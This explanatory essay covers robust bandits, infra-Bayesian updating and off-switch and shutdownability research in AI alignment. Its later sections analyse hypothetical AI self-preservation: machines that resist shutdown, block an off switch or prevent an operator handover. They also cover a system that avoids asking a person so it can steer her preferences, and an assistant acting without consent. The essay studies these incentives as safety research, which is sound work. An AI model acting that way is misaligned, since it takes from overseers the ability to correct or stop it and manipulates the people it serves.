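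The best fixed option always earns at least the guaranteed value on average, so an agent that matches its average reward also secures the guarantee. With two rows, the agent could use Exp3 to meet both benchmarks. The guaranteed value, which is the weaker benchmark, becomes useful when there are too many options to try one by one. Existing methods for infinitely many options require the reward to vary regularly from one option to the next. For example, adversarial linear bandits require it to be a linear function of the option in each round. Kosoy requires only that the credal sets vary regularly, and within them the adversary can give neighbouring options very different rewards.

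### Learning what the adversary cannot change

Kosoy's traffic example has infinitely many options. A city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema on separate roads, and a third road crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema trips depends on the weather, the films and the lights, and follows no known law.

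Suppose the lights have a 60-second cycle. If a road has a red light for r seconds, a driver meets it with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the average wait is r²/120. If red lasted longer on the cinema road than on the beach road, the worst case would send everyone to the cinema. Raising the beach road's red time to match would not worsen that case, and it would help drivers on the third road. The best guarantee therefore comes from equal red times. If there are 0.8 units of leisure trips and 0.2 units of traffic on the third road, total waiting time is

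(0.8r² + 0.4(60 − r)²)/120,

which is lowest at r = 20. The city can learn the two averages and hence the best red time, although it never learns where residents will go tomorrow.

Kosoy's results rest on four assumptions, all of which this example satisfies:

- Each credal set restricts only the average outcome, here the average traffic on each road.
- The restriction consists of linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal 0.8", together with the basic limits on outcomes.
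- The reward changes gradually with the outcome and is convex in it.
- The equations depend linearly on a finite number of unknown parameters.

Her algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses compatible with the data. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value and repeatedly chooses the best option under it. If the average outcome fits that hypothesis, the agent earns at least the hypothesis's guaranteed value, up to noise, which is no lower than the guaranteed value of the true hypothesis. If the average outcome does not fit, the agent can discard a substantial part of its set. The agent is therefore optimistic about which credal sets are true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do within them. The proof shows that the set can shrink substantially only a limited number of times before the remaining errors are too small to matter.

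When there are finitely many possible outcomes, IUCB's regret is at most of order

(R/S) × Z² × √(WN),

apart from logarithmic factors. Z is the dimension of the space of unknown parameters and W the number of equations. R resembles a condition number, which measures how far a calculation can magnify an estimation error.

S measures how sharply the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. For example, if the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the equation picks out a line 0.995 from the centre, the part of the line inside the disc is 0.20 long. If the agent places the line at 0.990 instead, it estimates that length as 0.28, so an error of 0.005 greatly changes its estimate of what the adversary can do. The same error for a line through the centre changes the length by less than 0.002 percent.

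Regret can grow much more slowly, with the logarithm of N, if hypotheses that differ about the best option also lead to clearly different predictions about it. The two rows of urns do not meet this condition because their ranges overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. If the ranges were 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.3, about 2,800 draws would reduce the chance of misidentifying a row to one in a million. About 460 more draws would make an error ten times less likely.

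The assumption about equations excludes natural credal sets in which the agent knows only that some average lies above or below a limit. Such sets cause no difficulty with two options, as the urns show, but Kosoy proves that they can cause very large regret with infinitely many. In the limiting case of her counterexample, the average outcome can be any point in a ball except in a cap on one side, and the agent does not know where the cap is. The agent does well only if the adversary's most damaging reply would lie in the cap, where the adversary cannot choose it. Each failure rules out only one location for the cap, and in many dimensions there are a great many possible locations. In 21 dimensions, with rewards between −1 and 1, every algorithm can have a regret of more than 46,000 over a million rounds.

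### Which problems can an agent learn?

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) renamed these problems robust bandits and extended the theory to almost any class of hypotheses. They measure the difficulty of a class with the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Suppose an agent has a forecast of what each option will yield. If a hypothesis has credal sets within a small distance ε of this forecast, the agent's planned choices will not quickly distinguish the hypothesis from the forecast. The coefficient is roughly the regret the agent may incur under such hypotheses even with the best plan.

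If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can forecast well enough, its regret grows no faster than the number of rounds raised to some power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound. Distance is measured only from the forecast to the hypothesis. A forecast of 0.5 has distance zero from a hypothesis that allows the range 0.4 to 0.8, because the adversary could choose 0.5 every time.

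Appel and Kosoy produce the forecasts by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who gains when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts do not fit it. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than the total, which is impossible.

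Appel and Kosoy also add a pessimistic bettor to this market, who profits whenever forecasts of reward are too high. Without this bettor, forecasts could stay too optimistic without ever contradicting a true hypothesis. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an option's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, but it might keep the agent from choosing a better option. Over 10,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic bettor limits the total overestimate to about 411 with 95 percent probability.

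For Kosoy's original problem, the new method reduces the factor Z² in the regret bound to Z, the same dependence on dimension as for ordinary linear bandits. The guarantee also extends to friendly environments. If several hypotheses are true at once, an agent with low regret under all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

Appel and Kosoy do not consider how much computation their algorithm needs. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds. It applies when the options and outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and linear equations define the credal sets. Their motive is AI alignment. When an AI system operates among people and other AI systems as complex as itself, we cannot expect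 its hypotheses to include an exact description of its surroundings, but some partial description may still be true.

In a first version, the algorithm plays one option for a block of n rounds and checks whether the average outcome fits what it has learned so far. The noise in this average is about 1/√n. If the outcome fits, the block costs about n × 1/√n = √n in regret. If it does not, the block may cost as much as n, but the algorithm learns enough that this can happen only about log n times. Ignoring logarithms, total regret over T rounds is about

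n + T/√n.

For a million rounds, the best block length is about 10,000, and regret is of order 20,000. The final version checks the outcomes after every round and ends a block as soon as they are clearly surprising. This lowers the regret to order √T, which is 1,000 here. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement when they gave it their notes.

Small changes, such as having the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, make the problem NP-hard. An efficient method for it would also solve many problems that have no known efficient method. A simplex is the natural shape when there are finitely many outcomes and the agent cares about their probabilities. In that case, even an agent that knew the true credal sets would struggle to find the option with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding that option is easy but learning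 is still hard.

### Keeping the value of what did not happen

These bandits start afresh every round. When a decision has several steps, the agent also has to update its credal set partway through, and the obvious way to update it can make the agent abandon its plans.

Suppose an urn holds 30 balls, of which 10 are red and the other 20 are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Contract R pays 1 if the ball drawn is red or yellow, and contract B pays 1 if it is black or yellow. The chance that R pays is between 1/3 and 1, while the chance that B pays is exactly 2/3, so a maxmin agent chooses B. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. It now prefers R, whose lowest chance is 1/3, and would pay to switch. The agent could have foreseen this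 reversal, because both contracts pay the same if the ball is yellow and so its choice only ever mattered if the ball was not yellow.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism since 2020, with an update rule that avoids such reversals. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the rule and implement it. The agent's set contains pairs of a weighted probability distribution λμ and a fixed amount c. Each pair values a plan with payoff f at

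λE[f] + c,

where E is the expected value under μ, and the agent uses the lowest of these values. After an observation, the agent removes the ruled-out branches from each distribution but adds what its plan would have earned in them, weighted by their probability, to c. It then rescales the set so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1.

In the example, let s be the share of black balls, between 0 and 2/3, so the share of yellow balls is 2/3 − s. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it sets c to 2/3 − s, because either contract would have paid 1 on yellow. Contract R is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − s) = 1 − s, which can be as low as 1/3, and contract B is worth s + (2/3 − s) = 2/3. These are the same values as before the observation, so the agent still prefers B. A small s makes B look bad once yellow is ruled out, but it also means that yellow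 was likely, and c counts what B would have paid on yellow.

The disadvantage is that the agent's choice depends on something that can no longer happen. If neither contract had paid anything on yellow, c would be zero and the agent would prefer R. Two agents with the same evidence and the same remaining payoffs can therefore choose differently. This cannot happen with a single distribution, because c then adds the same amount to both options, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

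An agent can also avoid reversals by choosing a different credal set. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) treats consistency over time as a requirement of rationality and cites Epstein and Schneider's result that updating each distribution separately is consistent only if the set is rectangular. A rectangular set allows every combination of the ranges at successive steps. Epstein and Schneider's refilled-urn model builds such a set. In the example, however, a rectangular set would combine a 1/3 chance that the ball is not yellow with a 1/3 chance that it is red if not yellow. The chance of red would then be 1/9, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

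*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) defends some reversals. In that model, as under Epstein and Schneider's α test, the agent updates only the priors that remain plausible after the new information. Changing a plan may be reasonable because the agent has learned something about its priors since making the plan. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids reversals without changing its initial credal set, which matters for an AI system that must carry out long plans.

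### Two tests of an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on small problems. When its set contained only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

In Aryal and colleagues' first problem with ambiguity, the agent chooses between two arms that each pay 1 or nothing. The chance of a payout is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism sets both chances anew each round. The agent knows the ranges and always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of paying 1. It does this even if the first arm keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because the mechanism could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its chance when the agent switches.

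Aryal and colleagues compare this agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one pair of chances. A Bayesian agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5 a round relative to the better arm, if the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 a round, if the true chances are 0.7 and 0.4. But as they acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also pull the second arm. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a badly chosen prior more than any advantage over Bayesian reasoning in general. An agent that followed the unanimity rule could not rank the arms, because either may be better. With inertia, it would stay with the first arm if it had started there, and its guaranteed chance of reward would be only 0.3.

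The infra-Bayesian agent does learn in a second test. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky for the whole run. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm this is, but treats the type of world as ambiguous. It learns which arm gives rewards more often so that it can avoid that arm.

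| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

(The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the shortfall from an agent that knows the true world, which is a stricter benchmark than Kosoy's guaranteed value.)

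When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, it misses out on more than half of the reward it could have earned. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. If so, its median regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the better arm once and the worse arm 99 times.

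### When to ignore a visible pattern

In the first test, the agent does not exploit the better arm because it has a single credal set that applies afresh every round. This gives it only one hypothesis, so it has nothing to learn. Suppose the agent adds a second hypothesis, under which the first arm's chance of reward never falls below 0.6. Over 10,000 rounds, it can pull the first arm until its total reward is 200 less than 0.6 per round would have given, and then switch permanently to the second arm.

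If the first arm pays with a chance of 0.7 throughout, the agent earns about 7,000 instead of the roughly 4,000 that the second arm might have paid. If the mechanism is hostile, the agent still expects at least about 3,800, because its total when it abandons the first arm is about 200 below 0.6 per round and so cannot be much more than 200 below 0.4 per round. A hostile mechanism can keep the agent on the first arm for a while, but only by paying it enough rewards beforehand. The agent therefore risks losing 200 for the chance to earn 3,000 more. A strict maxmin agent rejects this trade however likely the pattern is to last, because it considers only the worst case.

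The trade is less attractive when there are few rounds. Over 100 rounds, the corresponding limit is 20, half of the guaranteed total of 40. With a single choice, the agent has no later round in which to recover a loss, so it has good reason to take the arm with the better guarantee.

Refusal is also right when testing the pattern is dangerous. In the second test, the loss from one catastrophe is larger than anything the agent could gain in a thousand rounds. A hundred pulls without a catastrophe would still leave the odds of a risky world at about 0.37 times their starting value, so the agent cannot establish that the arm is safe without taking a large risk.

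Caution is justified only if risky worlds are common enough. Pulling the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 a round in a safe world and loses 9.6 a round on average in a risky one, so it breaks even when the probability of a risky world is 4 percent. Under the maxmin rule, an agent that cannot rule out higher probabilities should avoid the arm. But if good evidence limits the probability to between 0 and 2 percent, the agent should use that range as its credal set. It then pulls the arm, because even in the worst case it gains 0.2 a round on average. Aryal and colleagues' agent allows any probability up to 1, which is too wide a range for a designer who has such evidence.

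As with the refilled urns, data can show that a credal set is too narrow but not that it is too wide. The agent can learn that a narrower set would work better only if it included narrower hypotheses from the start, and it has to accept some regret while testing them.

### When actions change the state

In a Markov decision process, an action also affects the agent's next state, as a robot's movement affects where it will be. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. A robust Markov decision process replaces these probabilities with a credal set for each state and action, and nature picks a distribution from that set. This is equivalent to a game against an opponent who wants the agent to fail.

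Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode as one round of a robust bandit, where the option is a policy for the episode and the outcome is the sequence of states, actions and rewards. Much of the earlier work assumed that the agent trains in a simulator and that the real transition probabilities lie within a known distance of the simulated ones. Their agent instead learns the credal sets from the environment itself. Their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, compared with the 2/3 power in the best earlier bound, but they do not know whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the new bound. They measure regret against the guaranteed value because, in some of these problems, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

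The guarantee can depend on whether nature chooses once or at every step, as the value of Epstein and Seo's tickets on two draws did. Suppose a boat needs an eastward current to reach an island and a westward current to return, and the chance p of an eastward current is between 0.2 and 0.8. If nature chooses p once for the whole trip, the round trip succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.16. If nature can choose again before the return, it can lower each leg's chance of success to 0.2, and the guarantee falls to 0.04. A maxmin agent with another plan that yields the same reward with probability 0.1 would take the boat in the first case but not in the second.

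The timing matters when different steps have different worst cases, or when the agent can use one step to learn about the next, as it can with a fixed urn. If both legs needed an eastward current, the timing would not matter, because nature's worst choice would be 0.2 on both legs and the guarantee would be 0.04 either way.

Appel and Kosoy let nature choose at every step in response to everything that has happened so far. An agent can then plan backwards, starting with the worst case for the last step, and it stays consistent because the credal set is rectangular. Its guarantee also holds if nature chooses only once, but is then lower than it needs to be. In the boat example it would be 0.04, when the agent could have relied on 0.16.

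## Machines that serve people whose preferences change

Lasting uncertainty was a burden for the investors and learners in the earlier cases, but it can be useful in a machine that acts on someone's behalf. Uncertainty about what that person wants gives the machine a reason to let them overrule it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of this. A machine is designed to maximise a person's utility but has only uncertain information about what the person values. It can take an action worth U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. A person who judges well allows the action only if U is positive, so deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise.

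Suppose the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. There is a 31 percent chance that U is negative, and in those cases it averages −0.64. Deferring avoids these losses, so it gains 0.31 × 0.64, or about 0.20. For a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the gain over acting is

σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With the mean still at 0.5, the gain is about 0.05 if the standard deviation is 0.52, and about five billionths if it is 0.1.

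Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Deferring helps only because the person's decision depends on U. If the switch were triggered at random, the machine would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

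### When the machine has finished learning

The machine gains less from deferring to people as it learns what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses an objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. (Russell is a co-author of the off-switch paper.) If people know better than the machine what they want, the machine does well to defer to them, but it may do even better to watch them until it has learned what they want and then pursue that itself. Once it has nothing left to learn, it has no reason to defer. A machine that predicts this may resist being switched off now, because that would prevent it from learning what people want and acting on it later.

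This matters mainly because the machine may not learn the truth, since it can only choose among the possibilities it started with. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a machine plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Once it has learned the colour, it will be as wrongly certain as Marinacci and Massari's agent was that the urn held two white balls. If people then try to switch it off, it has no hypothesis under which they could be right.

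Preventing the machine from learning does not help either. A machine that cannot resolve its uncertainty will act on an average of the possibilities. If it thinks people want either paperclips or staples and can never find out which, it might make half paperclips and half staples and ignore any objections.

The table shows whether the gain lasts when preferences keep changing. It compares a fixed U with one that follows the random walk from the trading example, where the posterior variance settled at 0.27 (a standard deviation of 0.52). The comparison assumes that the machine's estimate stays at 0.5.

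| Observations of the person | Gain from deferring, fixed preference | Gain from deferring, drifting preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.000000005 | 0.05 |

So drift can give the machine a lasting reason to defer, but that reason may be weak. If the machine's estimate of U rises to 2, the gain from deferring falls below 0.00001 even though the preference is still drifting. If waiting for an answer reduces utility by 0.1, the machine asks at the start and stops after a few observations.

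The gain also depends on how well the machine can observe the person. If the variance of the noise in each observation is 0.01 instead of 1, the standard deviation settles at about 0.1 and the gain almost disappears. Deferring helps only if the person knows something about today's preference that the machine cannot find out more easily in another way. So a machine that predicts people very well could stop deferring to them while their preferences were still changing.

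A change of operator has a larger but shorter effect. If the machine's only information about the new operator is the original distribution, the gain jumps back to 0.20. It then falls as before, to below 0.01 after eight observations if the new operator's preference is fixed. The jump occurs only if the machine is built to serve whoever is in charge. A machine built to serve the first operator would gain nothing from the second operator's verdict and might try to prevent the handover.

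### People who judge badly

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the assumption that the person's answer reveals U. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking first has an expected value of 40.5. But her answer could be misleading, because she misspeaks, deceives herself or answers strategically. If the chance of that is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better to book without asking.

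Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer if he were free to ignore it. At an error rate of 2 percent, a refusal leaves a 16 percent chance that she would like the hotel. The booking is then worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob would book anyway. Neth concludes that valuing information is different from deferring.

The 1.2 percent limit is so low because Rob is already fairly sure. Let G be the gain from deferring to someone who never errs. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the stakes, deferring beats acting only if

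ε < G/(μ + 2G).

For Neth's hotel, G is 0.5 and μ is 40, so Rob should ask unless Alice is wrong more than 1.2 percent of the time. Neth also cites an earlier example of Russell's in which the booking is worth between −40 and 60. There G is 8 and μ is 10, which raises the limit to 31 percent. In the normal example, the limit is 22 percent before any learning. It falls to 8 percent once the variance for a drifting preference has settled, and to about one in a hundred million after 100 observations of a fixed preference. A machine that stays uncertain therefore has reason to keep asking even if the person sometimes answers wrongly.

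Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider people who err mostly when little is at stake. The probability that such a person allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means worse judgment. For normal beliefs, the gain from deferring is then

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how quickly the probability of allowing the action rises with U, and a correction is a decision against the machine's best guess. If the machine is nearly certain, the first term vanishes and only the loss from being overruled remains. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, deferring loses about 0.06. Sometimes the machine is right not to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and shows that the machine's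 choice depends on only five statistics.

According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, machines that have information a person lacks sometimes avoid shutdown under optimal play, even when the person they assist is perfectly rational.

A designer might try to strengthen a machine's deference by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They also find that extra uncertainty reduces this value more when the machine has more actions to choose from. Assuming that preferences drift faster than they do would have the same drawback.

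Neth worries that if people can err, the machine's deference depends on its prior. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but they must now specify a reasonable prior over those preferences, which may be just as hard. If preferences actually change, the task is harder still, because the prior must also include a law for how they change.

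### Deferring with a credal set

So far the machine has had a single distribution over U. Suppose instead that U is either −1 or 1, and that the machine's credal set contains every probability p from 0 to 1 that U = 1. The person judges perfectly.

| Option | If U = −1 | If U = 1 | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Deferring weakly dominates both alternatives: it is never worse than either and sometimes better. But the maxmin rule compares only the lowest expected values, so it ranks deferring and switching off equally. The machine needs a further rule to break the tie, such as choosing an option that is not weakly dominated.

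The unanimity rule does not favor deferring either, because deferring is not better under every distribution. It is no better than switching off if p is 0, and no better than acting if p is 1. Under Bewley's inertia, a machine that is off stays off, which is harmless, but a machine that is already acting keeps acting without deferring.

These problems disappear if the credal set excludes extreme values of p. Deferring is worth p, acting is worth 2p − 1 and switching off is worth 0, so deferring beats the better alternative by the smaller of p and 1 − p. If p lies between 0.1 and 0.9, that margin is at least 0.1 under every distribution in the set, so both rules now choose to defer.

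If U never changes, observations push p towards 0 or 1 and the advantage vanishes, as in the objection to the off-switch game. If the person's preference may instead change before every decision by no known law, as the contents of the refilled urns did, the range for p stays at 0.1 to 0.9 and the machine always has a reason to ask. Unlike the drifting normal belief, this argument doesn't require a law of change, but it does require the limits of 0.1 and 0.9, which past decisions cannot establish.

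Human error causes more trouble here than with a single distribution. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth p − ε. With an error rate of 15 percent, the lowest value is −0.05, so a maxmin machine switches itself off. Under the unanimity rule, the machine can no longer rank deferring against either alternative. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, any error rate above zero makes the maxmin machine switch itself off, which leaves it safe but useless.

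Neth also points out that agents with imprecise beliefs sometimes prefer not to learn. Suppose an action yields 2 if Alice likes it and −1 if she does not. Both are equally likely, so acting is worth 0.5. The machine can listen to her first, but it has no information about how often she means what she says. If it updates each of its distributions separately, then after either answer the probability that she likes the action could be anything from 0 to 1. A maxmin machine would then switch itself off regardless of her answer, which yields 0, so it prefers to act without listening. The infra-Bayesian update rule removes this aversion because the machine keeps to its original plan, but that plan is to act regardless of her answer.

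### Preferences that the machine can change

The agent could not influence what went into the next refilled urn, but a machine that serves people may change what they want. Neth notes that Rob might have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy, and that Russell has raised the same concern about social media algorithms that maximise engagement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses this situation, in which it is no longer obvious which preferences the machine should serve.

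Suppose a recommendation system can show someone either news or angry arguments. At present she would rate a month of news at 6 and a month of arguments at 4. After one month of arguments she would come to rate them at 9. The value of each plan over a year depends on which of her preferences count:

| Preferences that count | News all year | Arguments all year |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 72 | 48 |
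| Those she has in each month | 72 | 103 |
| Those she has at the end | 72 | 108 |

If the system aims to satisfy the preferences she has in each month, it does best by showing her arguments. If it asked her in the first month, she would refuse, because she prefers news at that point. The system therefore does better by not asking, even though she knows her own current preferences perfectly. From the second month on, it can safely ask, because she will approve.

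Counting only her initial preferences would prevent this, but it would also block changes that people welcome. The numbers could be the same in an example with television in place of the news and piano lessons in place of the arguments, and most people would want the machine to suggest the lessons.

A system that was unsure which preferences count could treat the three rows of the table as a set of standards and apply the maxmin rule to them. It would choose news over arguments, but also television over the piano. Under the unanimity rule it could not rank either pair, and with inertia it would leave her with whatever she was doing before. No method that uses only these numbers can distinguish the two cases, because they differ in how her preferences changed, and she might endorse one kind of influence and resent the other.

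Changing preferences therefore keep the machine uncertain, which gives it a reason to ask people what they want, but they also give it a reason to steer the change. A machine that serves only today's preferences instead has an incentive to stop people from changing their minds.

### Training on comparisons from different times

The machines that most people use learn about preferences from records. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to favour the answers they chose. Its usual form weights old and new comparisons equally, so the model may learn preferences that people no longer have.

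*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts direct preference optimisation to preferences that drift over time. It assumes that each recorded comparison reflects preferences at the time it was made, and it multiplies the comparison's weight by a factor γ below 1 for every period that has passed since.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose people compare the same two kinds of answer, A and B, once per period. For 1,000 periods they choose A 80 percent of the time. Their preferences then change, and over the next 50 periods they choose A only 20 percent of the time. Without the terms that keep the model close to its starting point, the fitted probability of choosing A is the weighted share of past choices:

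| Method | Estimated chance that people choose A | Typical error if preferences never change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.77 | 0.012 |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.064 |

With discounting, the estimate is much closer to the current 0.20. But if preferences are stable, discounting makes random variation in people's choices affect the estimate about five times as much. Choosing γ involves the same compromise as choosing a window for drifting data, and it depends on a guess about how fast preferences change.

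Discounting also assumes that a reversal reflects a change in what people want. But reversals can also occur because annotators usually have to pick one of two answers even if they cannot rank them, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that such an annotator will appear irrational, because she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A method that discounts old data would mistake her preferential gap for a series of changes in preference.

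Repeating a question within a short time would help to distinguish slow drift in someone's preferences from a gap in them. Someone whose preferences drift slowly should usually give the same answer twice in one afternoon, while someone with a gap may not. Careless answers could also differ, so letting annotators leave a pair unranked would be better still. Benavoli and colleagues want machines to handle this kind of incompleteness. The distinction also matters for deference. In their version of the off-switch game, a machine always stays under the supervision of a rational person, but it stays under the supervision of a person with limited rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. Forcing people to rank everything makes them look less rational and so gives the machine less reason to defer.

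### A machine with no preference about when it stops

All of these approaches try to give the machine a reason to accept shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training machines to have no preference about when they are shut down. He calls a possible life of the machine a trajectory, and its length is the time until shutdown. The machine should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

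Indifference would not be enough, because if the machine were exactly indifferent between a short and a long trajectory, a slight improvement to the long one would make the machine prefer it, and the machine might then resist shutdown. With a preferential gap, the machine would still have no preference after such an improvement. Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, although they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. His machine's gaps are stronger than this person's, because no improvement, however large, would create a preference.

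Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The machine prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random. Unlike Bewley, he does not rely on inertia, because some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

Outside simple test environments, nearly every plan leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. Thornley argues that POST and some other conditions then lead the machine to maximise expected utility while ignoring how its plan affects the chance of early or late shutdown. He calls this Neutrality+. Suppose a machine can work, which earns its user 10 if shutdown comes early and 30 if it comes late. The two are equally likely. Alternatively, it can spend 1 to block the off switch, which raises the probability of late shutdown to 90 percent.

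| Plan | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected earnings | Sum used under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Block the switch, then work | 9 | 29 | 27 | 38 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch. The machine that satisfies Neutrality+ considers only that blocking reduces its payoff by 1 in either case, so it works instead of blocking. It can easily rank these two plans, and Thornley says such machines have complete preferences once people put them to use.

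This machine does not need to know or care what people want. Thornley's example is a machine that prefers more paperclips among trajectories of the same length. It keeps making paperclips until someone shuts it down, but it will not give up paperclips to prevent the shutdown. If people's preferences change and the machine keeps pursuing the old ones, they can still stop it, but they have to notice the problem themselves because the machine has no incentive to check whether their preferences have changed.

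### Training for neutrality and its cost

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way of training machines to satisfy POST. The machine moves around a small grid and collects coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier runs. The training method multiplies its reward by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

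where i is the number of the run, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often the machine has already chosen the current length, and λ is 0.9. If there are two lengths and the first two runs were both long, the multiplier on the third run is 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. The machine does best by varying the length, and since it cannot remember its earlier choices, it has to do so at random.

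Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness as the share of available coins that the machine collects, given the length of its run. They measure neutrality as the entropy of its choice between lengths, which is 1 when it chooses evenly between two. On grids new to the machines, those trained with two different algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. For a single grid, a neutrality of 0.75 means that the machine chooses one length about 21 percent of the time and the other about 79 percent. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

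The grid machines were also 11 and 18 percent more useful than machines trained in the ordinary way. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the machines from fitting the training grids too closely. The grids are very small, and Cullen and colleagues consider experiments in larger, more realistic environments a priority.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this definition of usefulness hides how many coins a neutral machine gives up. Suppose the machine can collect 2 coins in a short run or 4 in a long one. A machine that maximises coins collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral machine would average only 51, yet its usefulness score would still be 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would match the everyday meaning of usefulness better, but a machine that scored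 well on that measure would have to prefer longer runs, and removing that preference is what causes the loss.

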